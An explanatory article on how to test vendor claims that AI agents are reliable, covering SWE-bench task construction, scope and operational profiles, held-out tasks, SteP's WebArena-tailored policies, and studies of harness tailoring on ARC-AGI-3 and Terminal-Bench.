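# How to test vendor claims that AI agents are reliable only on narrow tasks

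## What a claim of reliability says

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Companies sell agents that fix software bugs, answer customers and handle paperwork, and they often advertise them as reliable. Some vendors say, more cautiously, that agents in general are reliable only on narrow, well-defined jobs. To check either claim, a buyer needs to know which tasks it covers, what counts as success, and how much preparation and help went into the result, but vendors usually leave most of this out.

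Software maintenance is a convenient place to see what is missing, because a computer can check much of the work by running it.

### One task, from bug report to grade

A user of Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, reported that it crashed on a small data file in a format called QDP. The file contained the command "read serr 1 2", and Astropy accepted such commands only in capitals. The QDP program itself accepts either case, and people write many of these files by hand. Programmers call a report like this an issue, which is a ticket on a project's tracker that describes a bug or asks for a feature. The fix required changing two lines in Astropy's repository, the full collection of its code, which has about 1,800 files and 800,000 lines. One change made Astropy ignore case when it recognises a command. The other did the same for "NO", the format's marker for a missing value, which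 the user had not mentioned.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turns this repair into a test for language models. The model receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the repair, and it has to return a patch, which is a list of lines to delete and add. It does not see the human repair or the tests that came with it. A program then applies the patch and runs nine tests. One fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it checks whether the bug is gone. The other eight pass on the old code and must still pass, which guards against a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else.

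Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, failed this task. It found the pattern that spelled the command in uppercase and changed it to lowercase, so Astropy would have rejected the files it used to accept. The patch failed the new test and some of the old ones.

Claude 2 worked here as a bare model. Jimenez and colleagues put the issue and the relevant code into a single prompt, and the model answered with a patch it could not try out. An agent could have reproduced the crash, edited the file, run the project's existing tests and tried again if they failed. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, makes this possible. It is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory, checks and control logic. A run is one attempt at one task, from reading the issue to handing in the patch. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". The grader decides whether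 the run succeeded. For the Astropy task it is a program that runs nine tests, and for other work it may be a second model or a person. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grader and a scoring rule.

### How SWE-bench makes its tasks

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, all made from past repairs by the same procedure. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human repair, and threw out every candidate that would not install or in which no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function that the human repair introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. The process kept 95 of Astropy's 9,469 pull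 requests.

A model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. A task counts as resolved only if every test on its list passes. A test that produces no result counts as a failure, and a patch also fails if it still can't be applied to the code after one automatic attempt to fix its formatting. The typical task has one test for the bug and 51 for existing behaviour, and the human fix changed around 15 lines.

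About one pull request in forty passed the filter, which limits what a score can mean. The filter excludes work that nobody described in an issue, work without tests, and work in languages other than Python. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) examines a popular 500-task subset that human annotators screened for clarity and fairness. Bug fixes make up 87% of it. The annotators estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish about nine in ten of the tasks in less than an hour. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and some tasks have faulty tests. A vendor's score on SWE-bench Verified therefore mainly measures how well an agent makes small, clearly described repairs to famous Python projects, not how well it does software engineering in general.

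Scores on SWE-bench have risen very fast. The best score in the original 2023 experiments, in which models had to work from automatically retrieved files, was 1.96%. Anthropic reports that models later went from 40% to over 80% on the Verified subset within a year. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended dropping Verified because its tasks had increasingly leaked into training data. The suggested replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, also takes its tasks from the history of real projects and grades them with tests. OpenAI reports that leading models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on Pro's public tasks in eight months.

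### The parts of a testable claim

A vendor might advertise, "Our agent reliably handles maintenance tickets." No result could contradict this claim, because it doesn't specify which tickets it covers or what counts as handling them. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's guide to managing AI risk, adopts a definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The vendor's claim states neither the requirement nor the conditions, so there is nothing to measure.

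A version that somebody could test might read like this:

> Version 3.2 of our agent, with the model and settings listed in the appendix, resolves bug tickets for Python web services when the ticket includes steps that reproduce the fault. A ticket counts as resolved if the agent's change passes the project's existing tests and a new test for the fault, which the agent never sees. A ticket that the agent hands back counts as unresolved. Nobody helps the agent between the ticket's arrival and the finished change. The agent gets one run per ticket, with a limit of one hour and $5. We tested the agent on 200 such tickets, chosen at random from those that arrived after we finished building it. It resolved 170 of them, or 85% (95% confidence interval: 79% to 89%).

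It is longer and it would sell fewer licences. But each part is there because changing it can change the number.

A reliability claim should first identify the exact system tested, including the model version, harness, settings, budget and human help that produced the result. The model's name alone is not enough. In figures that Brand and Denain collected, GPT-4o resolved 23% of SWE-bench Verified with one harness and 33.2% with another. Anthropic's guide likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together.

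A reliability claim also has a claimed scope, the set of tasks and conditions over which it is meant to hold. A reader should be able to tell from a ticket alone, before any run, whether it is in scope. "Python web service, with steps to reproduce" is specific enough for this, but with "suitable tickets" the vendor can decide what was suitable after seeing the result.

The success criterion has to refer to the state of the world after the run rather than to the agent's own report. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked the flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

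A reliability claim can easily leave out human help, which often comes before or after the part that the vendor demonstrates. Somebody may have picked the tickets, rewritten the unclear ones, answered a question halfway through or discarded bad patches at the end. This help affects both the measured reliability and the decision whether to use the agent. Princeton researchers argue in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that an agent with 90% accuracy may be adequate for work that a person reviews but not for unreviewed work.

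An agent's score depends on its budget. Language models give different answers on different attempts, so more attempts produce more successes wherever something can pick out the good answers. A buyer who will pay for only one run per ticket therefore learns little from a score that took fifty runs per task. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites an extreme case in which AlphaCode, a system for solving competition programming problems, went from close to 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries, and to over 30% with a million. In the paper's own experiments on 164 short coding problems, agents with about the same accuracy differed in cost by a factor of almost a hundred.

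The last element is the success rate with its uncertainty. If the vendor had resolved 17 of 20 tickets, the rate would still be 85%, but the interval would run from about 64% to 95%, which is compatible with an agent that fails on one ticket in three. The interval accounts only for chance in which tickets were sampled, not for how the agent would do on other kinds of tickets. With one run per ticket, it also cannot show whether the agent would fail on the same 30 tickets again or on a different 30.

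The rewritten claim omits the word "reliably", and I think the buyer should insist on that change, because whether 85% is enough depends on how the tool is used. It may be plenty when a developer checks the output. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, would want between 99.9% and 99.999% before they stopped worrying about how the agent fails in the remaining cases.

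### Two claims that vendors make

The claim "our agent is reliable" doesn't specify which tasks it covers, and customers tend to assume it covers theirs. In 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, took up a similar case involving Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text rather than an agent. Workado had advertised the detector as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text, and the underlying model had been trained or tuned only for academic writing. A customer who wanted to check blog posts could not have learned this from the advertisement. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time.

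The other claim, "agents are reliable only on narrow tasks", is stronger than it sounds. Because of the word "only", it means both that agents succeed often enough to rely on within some narrow scope and that they do not outside it. Results from within the scope do not support the second part.

If the vendor with the 200 Python tickets makes this claim, its results are decent evidence about reproducible bugs in Python web services. The vendor has no results for feature requests, so the success rate there is unknown and might be 20% or 80%. To support the claim that the agent is unreliable on feature requests, somebody has to draw a sample of them, run the agent on it under the same budget with an equally strict grader, and publish the rate. If the agent resolves 60 out of 200, the result supports the claim, at least for this agent and this kind of work. If it resolves 164, the "only" was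 wrong, because the agent is reliable on feature requests too.

Even a low score on features would not show that agents in general are unreliable outside narrow tasks, because the test covers only one product. The vendor may also have spent months preparing the agent for bugs and no time preparing it for features, in which case the low score could reflect the preparation more than any limit on what agents can do. The boundary between narrow and broader tasks also has to stay where it was before the runs. If every failed ticket is reclassified as not narrow, no result can count against the claim that agents are reliable on narrow tasks.

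Brand and Denain would take near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified as strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. Those scores would not be enough to show that models can do software engineering as a whole. It would also be a mistake to infer from the benchmark's narrowness that agents must be bad at system design, because the benchmark contains hardly any evidence about that skill either way.

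None of this counts against a reliability claim that the vendor explicitly limits to narrow tasks. A vendor can write "we tested these tasks and no others" without arguing that agents must be narrow to be reliable. Such a claim fits NIST's description of validation as confirming that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* also points out that a less capable system can be highly reliable "within its operating envelope". A firm that uses an agent to clear a backlog of reproducible Python bugs loses nothing if the agent cannot design a database, but the firm does need to recognise whether a ticket falls within the tested tasks before handing it over.

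## How wide a claim reaches

It can be hard to tell whether a new ticket falls within the tested tasks, because no new ticket is exactly like the old ones. A good result on 200 bug tickets from Python web services is strong evidence about next month's bugs in the same services, but weaker evidence about services that other teams wrote in other styles. A vendor has to state what range of tickets the claim covers, and the test has to cover that whole range.

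### Four levels of generality

A test can support a wide claim only if it includes held-out tasks, tasks that had no influence on building, adjusting or choosing the agent. Without them, a score may mean very little. Most agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that a program that only looked up stored answers could score 100% on many of these benchmarks.

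The claim determines how much the held-out tasks should differ from the tasks the developers worked with. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a suitable set of held-out tasks.

| Level | What the agent should handle | What testers should hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One kind of task from one stable source, such as US grade-school maths problems | New samples from the same source | 1 of 1 |
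| Task-specific | One kind of task under changing circumstances, such as booking flights on a site whose layout changes | Samples that differ from the development tasks | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Tasks in several fields, such as web browsing and robotics | Whole fields | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, and seven had no holdout and no stated plan to add one. Some of the others held out the wrong thing. ALFWorld, a benchmark of household chores in a simulated home, tests agents in rooms they have not seen, but on the same six types of chore. It therefore can't show whether an agent that puts away a mug in a new kitchen could also do a seventh type of chore, which a domain-general claim requires. Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, was the only domain-general benchmark to pass, because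 its designers held out two whole categories of website.

These counts date from mid-2024 and depend partly on guesswork, because many benchmark designers had not written down which level they intended and Kapoor and colleagues had to infer it. They read SWE-bench as a test of solving software issues in general and found its holdout too narrow, because the held-out repositories were in Python like all the rest. If they had read it as a test of repairs to popular Python projects, the same holdout would have been enough.

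### How SteP led the WebArena leaderboard

The web agent SteP is an example of what can go wrong when readers assume a result applies more widely than the test supports. In mid-2024 SteP led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including Reddit, the code-hosting site GitLab and an online shop. It scored 35.8%, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next agent.

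In *SteP*, Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) wrote a library of 14 "policies" for the agent, each a prompt with instructions for one kind of subtask, such as finding an order or creating a project. The language model picks a policy, follows it until the subtask is done and then returns to what it was doing before. One policy can call another, so the agent can search a list of repositories and search each repository's list of changes.

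The instructions include many details specific to WebArena's sites. To reach a Reddit user's page, the policy has the model add "/user/" and the user's name to the site's base address. To find product reviews in the shop's management system, the model should click "Reports", then "By Products", and search for only the first word of the product's name. The policy for shop orders even has the model reply that changing a delivery address is not possible. That was correct in WebArena's shop, but many real shops allow the change.

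In their paper, Sodhi and colleagues report a score of 33.5%, slightly lower than the one on the leaderboard, against 14.9% for the best earlier agent built on GPT-4. The 14 policies covered at least 50 of the benchmark's 170 types of request. The largest gains came on the shop and on Reddit, where the policies covered a larger share of the requests. On Reddit, the success rate rose from 11% to 59%. One would expect this pattern if much of the improvement came from the hand-written instructions.

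The scoring also had mistakes. In one run that Kapoor and colleagues examined, the Reddit copy blocked a post because the agent had posted too often. The agent noticed and stopped, but the log recorded a success. The same posting limit affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks, so it may also have caused SteP to fail some of them.

None of this makes SteP bad research. Sodhi and colleagues wanted to know whether a model does better with many short policies than with one long prompt, so they also tested an agent with as many of the same instructions as fit into a single 8,000-token prompt (a token is a word or part of a word). That agent scored 23%, against 33% for SteP. Both agents had hand-written knowledge of the sites, so this is a reasonable comparison of the two designs. The paper also lists the hand-written policies as a limitation, because someone has to write new ones for every new domain.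 A company that wants to automate twenty known procedures on its own website might gladly pay someone to write them. Kapoor and colleagues agree that the design made sense for fixed tasks that the developers knew in advance.

The leaderboard score was misleading for a buyer who took 35.8% as an estimate of how often the agent would succeed on the web. If Reddit changed the format of its URLs, the policy for finding users would fail every time. None of the 14 policies would apply on a travel site. Kapoor and colleagues predict that SteP would be drastically less accurate on unseen websites. This is very plausible, but it couldn't be checked on WebArena, which had no held-out sites.

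Scores on WebArena have since risen far above SteP's. The top system on Steel.dev's leaderboard stood at 74.3% in November 2026. On *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark with 300 tasks on 20 web applications, the best agent in the initial evaluation reached 37.0%. The gap doesn't show how much performance drops on unfamiliar sites, because the agents differ and the newer benchmark also requires them to understand audio and video.

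### Reliability for a stated mix of uses

Software engineers faced the problem of scope long before language models. A program usually has far more possible inputs than anybody could test, so its makers cannot show that it works on all of them. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, proposed measuring reliability relative to an operational profile, which specifies the inputs a program receives and how often each occurs. For example, in slides on a telephone service, Musa (1999) gives a probability of 0.18 to an answered voice call without a pager, 0.17 to an unanswered one and 0.15 to a fax. Testers then draw test cases in these proportions.

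An agent's overall success rate is the sum of pᵢ × rᵢ over all kinds of work, where pᵢ is the share of work that is of kind i and rᵢ is the fraction of that kind on which the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent resolves 85% of bugs with steps to reproduce them, 50% of bugs without them and 30% of feature requests. At a firm whose tickets divide 60/25/15 among these kinds, it would resolve 68% overall. At a firm with a 20/30/50 division, it would resolve 47%. Both firms could report their rates honestly, but neither rate would be much use to the other firm without the breakdown by kind of work.

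Every benchmark has such a profile, whether or not its designers chose it. For example, few buyers' workloads include as much Django as SWE-bench Verified does.

Musa and Ackerman also describe how a customer can check a supplier's claim. The two sides first agree on the operational profile. The customer then runs the software on cases drawn at random from it, and after each failure uses a chart to decide whether to accept the claim, reject it or keep testing. In their example, the supplier claims one failure per ten hours of processor time. After failures at 8 and 16 hours, the customer keeps testing, but if the third comes only after 62 hours, the customer can accept the claim. It is important to agree on the profile first, because afterwards either side could argue for the mix of cases that suits it.

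A profile is weak where rare work is important. If one ticket in a hundred concerns payments, a random sample of 200 will contain about two of them. The tester can draw extra payment tickets to measure the agent's success rate on them properly, then weight them at their true share of 1% in the overall figure.

### Conditions under which the system should work

An operational profile describes the work that arrives, which may include tasks the system should never attempt. Engineers of automated vehicles handle this by specifying an operational design domain. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard for describing driving automation, defines this as the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day and features of the road. One of the standard's examples is a driverless vehicle for use only on a military base, in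 daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Being unable to handle a motorway at night does not make this vehicle unreliable, provided that it stays off the motorway.

Another example is a highway driving system that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade briefly, the system can continue by using its map or following the car ahead. If they stay hidden for longer, it prompts the person in the vehicle to take over. An agent needs a similar fallback for work outside its scope, and a buyer should test for it.

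Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) apply the concept to AI agents in banks and similar firms in their working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. They propose that when a firm claims an agent is reliable, it should state the level of autonomy, domain, types of action and controls that the claim covers. Each part of the claim can then be tested. For instance, the claim about the domain fails if the agent carries on after leaving it. In one of the draft's examples, an agent reviews alerts about suspicious trades. It may close low-scoring alerts with a written reason, but it must pass on any alert that involves a restricted security or an unknown pattern. A test of this agent has to include alerts that it should pass on as well as alerts that it should close.

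Hsu and colleagues apply the claim to one deployment rather than to a product. The same agent poses different risks in a test environment, where it can only read data, than in a live system that it can change. A new model version, an added tool or wider permissions can narrow or void the claim. This is stricter than most software contracts, but a reliability measurement may no longer apply when the conditions it was made under change.

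### Hard cases

An agent might fix Python bugs well and Java bugs badly. The Java failures count against the vendor's claim if it covers "bug tickets", but not if it covers only Python bugs. A test set with only Python bugs is therefore too narrow for the "bug tickets" claim. The four levels do not settle whether a Java bug is the same task in new circumstances or a different task, but the vendor can avoid the question by naming the languages. Testing a claim about "software engineering" takes much more than adding Java bugs, because the field also includes designing systems, moving data between databases and reviewing other people's code.

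An agent that fails when a tool's interface changes is harder to judge. Suppose an agent closes tickets in a web-based tracker, and fails after an update moves the "close" button into a menu. A claim that names the old version of the tracker is still true, but worthless to a customer who has received the update. A claim that the agent "closes tickets in your tracker" covers the new layout, so the failures count against it. Many vendors would reply that their staff repair the agent within days of such a change. That may be good service, but the reliability then depends on the staff as well as the agent, so the claim should mention the staff and the days of waiting.

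How the agent fails also matters. If it reports that it cannot find the button, a person can close the ticket, but if it clicks whatever is now in the button's old position, it might delete the ticket.

The last case is an agent that works only in repositories with good tests. Like the highway system's need for visible lane lines, this is a legitimate condition if somebody can check it in advance. "Good" is too vague to check, but a buyer can measure in an afternoon whether the existing tests pass on the current version and execute at least 70% of the code. That threshold may predict success poorly, but the buyer will be able to see this in the results.

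Vendors may also assume, without noticing, that the code has tests. Every SWE-bench task comes from a repair with tests, so the score is probably a worse guide for an old, untested code base than for a project like Django.

### A scope that an outsider can sample from

A useful check on a written scope is whether a stranger could use it to draw a test sample without asking the vendor anything. "Bug tickets for Python web services, with steps to reproduce the fault" lets the stranger judge a ticket, but it does not indicate where to find the tickets. A fuller version might read:

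> This claim covers tickets opened between 1 January and 31 March 2027 in the 40 repositories listed in the appendix. We drew these at random from the 310 customer-owned Python web services whose existing tests pass in under ten minutes. A ticket is in scope if the customer labelled it "bug" on opening it and a tester saw the fault when following its steps. Tickets the customer also labelled "security" are out of scope. The agent can change the repository and run its tests, but it has no internet access. If we change the model, tools or permissions, the claim lapses until we repeat the test.

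The stranger now has a complete list of tickets and a rule for sorting them. The rule has to work before the agent starts, so it can't include some reasonable-sounding conditions. For example, it can't be limited to "fixes that affect no more than three files", because nobody knows how many files a fix will affect until somebody has written it. A vendor who wants to limit the scope to easy tickets has to identify them by something in the ticket itself.

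The tester draws repositories at random because tickets from one project resemble each other. Two hundred tickets from a single service would give a precise success rate for that service but little information about the other 309. For the same reason, even this scope covers only the vendor's present customers. It also does not guarantee that the tickets had no influence on the agent. Whether they did depends on how the tester builds and guards the held-out set.

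Before any runs, two people who do not work for the vendor can each sort the same 50 tickets as in scope or out of scope. If they disagree about one or two, the scope rule is probably worded well enough. If they disagree about fifteen, the vendor should rewrite it, because the measured success rate would depend on who sorted the tickets.

The vendor should also publish how many tickets the rule excludes. Suppose customers opened 1,100 tickets in the 40 repositories during those three months, and 420 were in scope. An agent that resolves 85% of the 420 resolves 357 tickets, or about a third of the total. The tester can also give the agent some of the 680 excluded tickets to see whether it hands them back.

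## Separating the agent's ability from a tailored setup

If an agent resolves 85% of the tickets from 40 repositories, much of that success may come from a tailored setup, which is a harness, prompt or workflow that somebody built with knowledge of the particular tasks in the job or the test. The vendor's engineers may have spent months reading the customers' code, writing instructions for each service and revising them whenever a ticket failed. Selling a tailored setup is legitimate, but the owner of a 41st repository needs to know how well the agent works before anyone has prepared it for that repository.

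### What a harness adds

Most ways a harness can raise a score have a general form and a tailored form. A prompt can include advice that is good in nearly every repository, such as reproducing a fault before editing code, or it can include the name of the file that holds the tax rates in one customer's billing service. A command line lets the model run a program instead of guessing what it does, while a command that resets one customer's test database helps only with that customer's tickets.

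Memory matters in long jobs because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness has to select what to keep. Keeping the model's own plans should help with any long job, while a stored list of past repairs helps only if the same faults come back. A fixed workflow has the model follow set steps, such as running the tests after every edit. That example should carry over to any repository with decent tests but do little in one without them. The 14 policies that Sodhi and colleagues wrote for SteP were also workflows, but they contained the menus and addresses of WebArena's own sites.

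A tester can read the harness to make a first guess about which gains will carry over to other tasks. That guess could be wrong, because the developers may have tried many wordings of a general-looking instruction and kept the one that happened to score best on their own tasks.

The gains from a tailored harness can be large. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, finds that scores on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, differ by well over their standard errors. It links these gaps to how the harnesses run commands, package information for the model and recover from errors, and to when they stop. The model was still a major determinant of success.

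### Preparing for one game and for a family of games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must experiment to learn what the controls do and what completes a level. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a typical human tester. Matching the human earns full marks for a level, while taking ten times as many actions earns 1%, because the scoring rule squares the ratio. Later levels count for more. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, has published 25 games and keeps 110 private.

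The Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), distinguishes two ways in which preparation can inflate a score. Task-specific overfitting means building an agent with knowledge of certain games and then testing it on those games. To show how far this can go, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training the model on many lookalike games or writing suitable strategies into the harness.

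Held-out games expose a harness built around particular games, but not preparation for the whole family of games, because the held-out games belong to that family too. Whether such preparation is a problem depends on the claim. The Foundation wants to measure general intelligence, so it discounts any preparation for its games. If a vendor claims only that its agent can repair Python web services, preparing the agent for Python web services in general is ordinary product development.

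The Foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and then ran those harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not had access to. The harnesses' effect varied widely between games. On a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

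*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the performance of such harnesses on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. The Duke example only partly supports this. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the paper lists as the researchers' targets, so the harness apparently carried over almost perfectly to one new game, TR87, and not at all to another, BP35. A tester who had held out only one of these games would have judged the harness either general or useless, depending on the game. The jump on TR87 also shows that the model could read the grid and play through the interface, so its 0% score without the harness did not prove that it lacked the ability.

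### When the plain setup is too plain

For its official leaderboard, the Foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. At the launch in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5% on the private games. This and the Duke result could mean that models do well on unfamiliar games only after somebody has prepared a harness for them, but later tests point to another explanation for many of the low scores.

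OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's models, after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but neither setting contains any information about the games, and the company uses both in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

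The effect was larger still for GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores on private games were 62.7% in the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. These scores came from runs with different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, but the gap was also large at matching settings. With maximum reasoning, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness for about $26,000 and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness for about $17,000. With low reasoning, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

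Changing the harness added 36 points at maximum reasoning and 80 at low reasoning, without any preparation for the games. A large gain from a new harness does not by itself prove that an agent is narrow, because the plain setup may only have lacked something the model needs for any long job, in this case a memory of its own reasoning.

ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it, so it is the better guide for a buyer who will use those features.

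Neither harness can show whether the model's training prepared it for this kind of game. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that training prepared models, deliberately or not, for its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of them, the model's reasoning used ARC's numbering of the colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. A tester has to try other kinds of work to find out how far an ability extends beyond such training. The Foundation warns that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world.

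The boundary between harness and model also changes as techniques from the harness are built into newer models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1. A vendor's harness may be a real advantage this year but unnecessary once the next model can do the same things by itself.

### The adaptation gap

To find out how much of a gain depends on the development tasks, a tester can compare the gain there with the gain from the same tailoring on held-out tasks. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, call the difference the harness adaptation gap:

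G = [D(tailored) − D(plain)] − [H(tailored) − H(plain)]

Here D is the mean score on the development tasks and H is the mean on the held-out tasks. If tailoring adds 20 points on development tasks and 5 on held-out tasks, the gap is 15. Subtracting the plain scores matters because one set of tasks may be easier than the other.

In Lehmann and Vahdati's study, the "plain" version is the first harness a model writes for itself, and the "tailored" version is the same harness after two revisions. Each model started from a nearly empty repository and wrote a harness, a program for playing ARC-AGI-3 games. The harness played five development games. The model then received its code, logs, scores and costs, revised it, and later repeated the process. No person edited the code or gave advice. Lehmann and Vahdati ran this procedure three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning setting,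 producing 27 lineages of three versions each. Every version played the five development games and 20 others that had no influence on it.

Before any revision, the average scores on the two sets of games were close, at 26.13 and 24.54 points out of 100. Two revisions added 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the held-out games, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. The difference between these gains, the adaptation gap, was 5.62 points, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77. About two-thirds of the gain on the development games therefore did not carry over to the held-out games, and because the held-out interval includes zero, the revisions may have brought no general improvement.

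Results varied widely around the average. Fifteen lineages did better on the held-out games after two revisions, and twelve did worse. One revision by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the held-out score from 29.24 to 53.56. In another lineage, the same model replaced a continuous conversation with separate calls and a limited memory, and the score fell from 43.95 to 21.99. This change introduced much the same kind of forgetting that had held the model back in the official harness. It also cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, so a developer focused mainly on cost might have considered it an improvement.

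Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on the held-out games, its scores had a standard deviation of about four points. A more serious limitation is that all 27 lineages used the same five development games, which may have been unusually easy to improve on. The intervals do not account for this choice of games. The gap stayed positive when any one development game was left out, ranging from 3.02 to 7.84 points, but five games is a small sample.

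The models were also free to keep the existing harness, but all 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati found that keeping whichever of the three versions did best on the development games would have raised the held-out gain from 2.80 to 4.53 points. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test. Still, it suggests asking a vendor who updates an agent every week whether anybody compares the new version with the old one before customers get it.

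A low score in this study could mean that the model wrote a bad harness or played badly with a good one. Lehmann and Vahdati separated these causes by letting some models play with harnesses that others had written. Two weaker OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, did no better with harnesses by Sol, so their own play limited them. Scores with Claude Sonnet 5's harnesses stayed near zero even when Sol played, so the harnesses were the problem.

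### Comparing tailoring with extra attempts

Tailoring a harness takes many trial runs, and an agent usually succeeds more often with more attempts at a task, even without tailoring. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether automatic tailoring does better than using the same number of attempts on the tasks directly. The team, led from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks, such as speeding up a database query or recovering an archive's password.

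In harness evolution, the agent attempts all the tasks, a second agent studies the logs and rewrites the shared harness, and the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues compared this with independent attempts, with successive attempts that each build on the previous one, and with rewriting the harness separately for each task. Every method started from the same minimal harness, which gave the model only a command line, and had five attempts per task. The table gives averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

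| Method | Success when the agent never sees test results | Success when any attempt that passes the tests counts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive attempts | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Separate harness changes for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution did worse than plain repetition in both columns. The right-hand figures are higher partly because the benchmark's own tests identify the successful attempt, and a customer with a new ticket has no such tests. The success rate of a single run with the evolved harness is more useful to a customer. Even after five rounds with access to the test results, this rate was 69.7%, only about two points above the original harness. A vendor who reports figures like those in the right-hand column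 could easily present the benefit of five attempts as the benefit of a better harness.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether an evolved harness helps with new tasks. They used 45 tasks to develop the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 for the final test. On those 34 tasks, the average success rate was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points.

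Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting to the development tasks. The evidence for overfitting is weaker than the evidence that the method did not help. A single run had hardly improved even on the tasks that shaped the harness, so there was little gain to lose. With only 34 test tasks, each is worth about three points, so a modest real improvement could also have gone unnoticed. The paper also suggests that the result may have been flat because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that these models can solve.

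The same team found the opposite on ARC-AGI-3. They let an agent change its own harness while it played each public game, and compared it with an agent that had the same number of actions but a fixed harness. The average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's score on one game, TR87, rose from 11.8 to 100. The agents wrote small tools, such as one that compares successive frames of the game.

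Each harness serves a single game, which is extreme tailoring, but the agent does the tailoring itself, within its budget, and can start again on the next game. Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether a finished harness carries over to other games, while Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent can adapt to the game it is playing, so the results do not conflict. If a vendor's agent studies each new repository before it starts work, a fair test has to let it do so and count the time and cost. The game results may not apply to maintenance work, where few tickets provide a running score. The game agents received detailed feedback as they played, and Wang and colleagues counted the best score at any point.

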